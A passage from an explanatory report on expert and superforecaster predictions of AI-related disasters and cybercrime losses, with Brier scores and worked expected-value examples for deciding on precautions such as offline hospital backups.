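Few people will remember a 2050 forecast when it resolves, but the survey also implies a forecast that can be checked in 2031. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. The implied probability of an event by then is about 15.5% for experts (0.62 × 0.25) and 17.5% for superforecasters (0.70 × 0.25). These figures are approximate because they are products of group medians.

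| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Brier score if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, experts | 2031 | 15.5% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Same, superforecasters | 2031 | 17.5% | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Same, experts | 2050 | 62% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Same, superforecasters | 2050 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Same, the public | 2050 | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, Saeri and colleagues' experts | Late 2030 | 21% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
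| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds, experts | 2028 | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Single AI-enabled attack costing over $10 billion, the example | End of 2028 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count for the question about restricting a release, because the models were already out.

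The 15.5% and 21% forecasts are hard to reconcile. The institute's question has a threshold of 50 deaths and covers any AI cause, while Saeri and colleagues used a threshold of a million deaths. The institute's event should therefore be much more likely, yet its experts gave it a lower probability over roughly the same period.

Some of the gap comes from method. The 21% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and it falls to 12% if governments and companies take practical precautions. It may also include intangible harms, or losses that build up over years. The experts also differed. Saeri and colleagues note that theirs have no record of accurate forecasting, rated only the risks they specialise in, and may be more worried than others in the field. The institute's lower figure is a better starting point for a forecast, although its experts have previously expected AI to progress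 more slowly than it did.

The survey's categories don't resolve the worked example either. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" losses begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion attack fits neither category.

The cybercrime forecasts will resolve sooner, because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. Experts expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031 they expected $46 billion and $70 billion. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, so the experts were forecasting slower growth in losses even if AI progress is rapid. In the tournament that began in 2022, individual forecasters did no better than extending the trend, so the cybercrime forecasts are a good test of whether forecasters can now do better.

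### Acting on a small probability

A precaution is worth its cost when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss the precaution would avert, is greater than the cost:

probability × loss averted > cost

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would then have to estimate losses from events that have never happened.

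Suppose the $10 billion attack has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $20 billion on average. Suppose also that a government could prevent 30% of that loss by spending $500 million on offline backups and emergency repair teams for hospitals, power companies and water companies. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.30 × $20 billion = $600 million, so the programme is just worth its cost. It breaks even at a probability of 8.3%. The expected saving would be only $180 million at the bottom of the forecast range, 3%, and about $1.9 billion at the top. Because the range includes probabilities on both sides of the break-even point, it is worth paying for a better forecast before deciding.

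The exact forecast hardly matters for many precautions. Suppose a hospital group has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $50 million. Tested offline backups would halve the loss and cost $100,000 a year. They would reduce the expected loss by $250,000 a year and would be worth buying at any annual probability above 0.4%, so a director who believes the chance is 1% and a consultant who believes it is 10% can agree to buy them.

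The formula treats a loss of $50 million as fifty times as bad as a loss of $1 million. If the larger loss would close the hospital, the group should be willing to pay more than the formula suggests, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss. Backups also help after an ordinary ransomware attack or a failed software update. The group can legitimately count such savings in favor of a precaution because doing so doesn't change the forecast.

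Raising the forecast to win approval can lead to overspending. If the officials behind the $500 million programme claimed a 50% chance instead of 10%, the same calculation would justify spending up to $3 billion, five times what the evidence supports.
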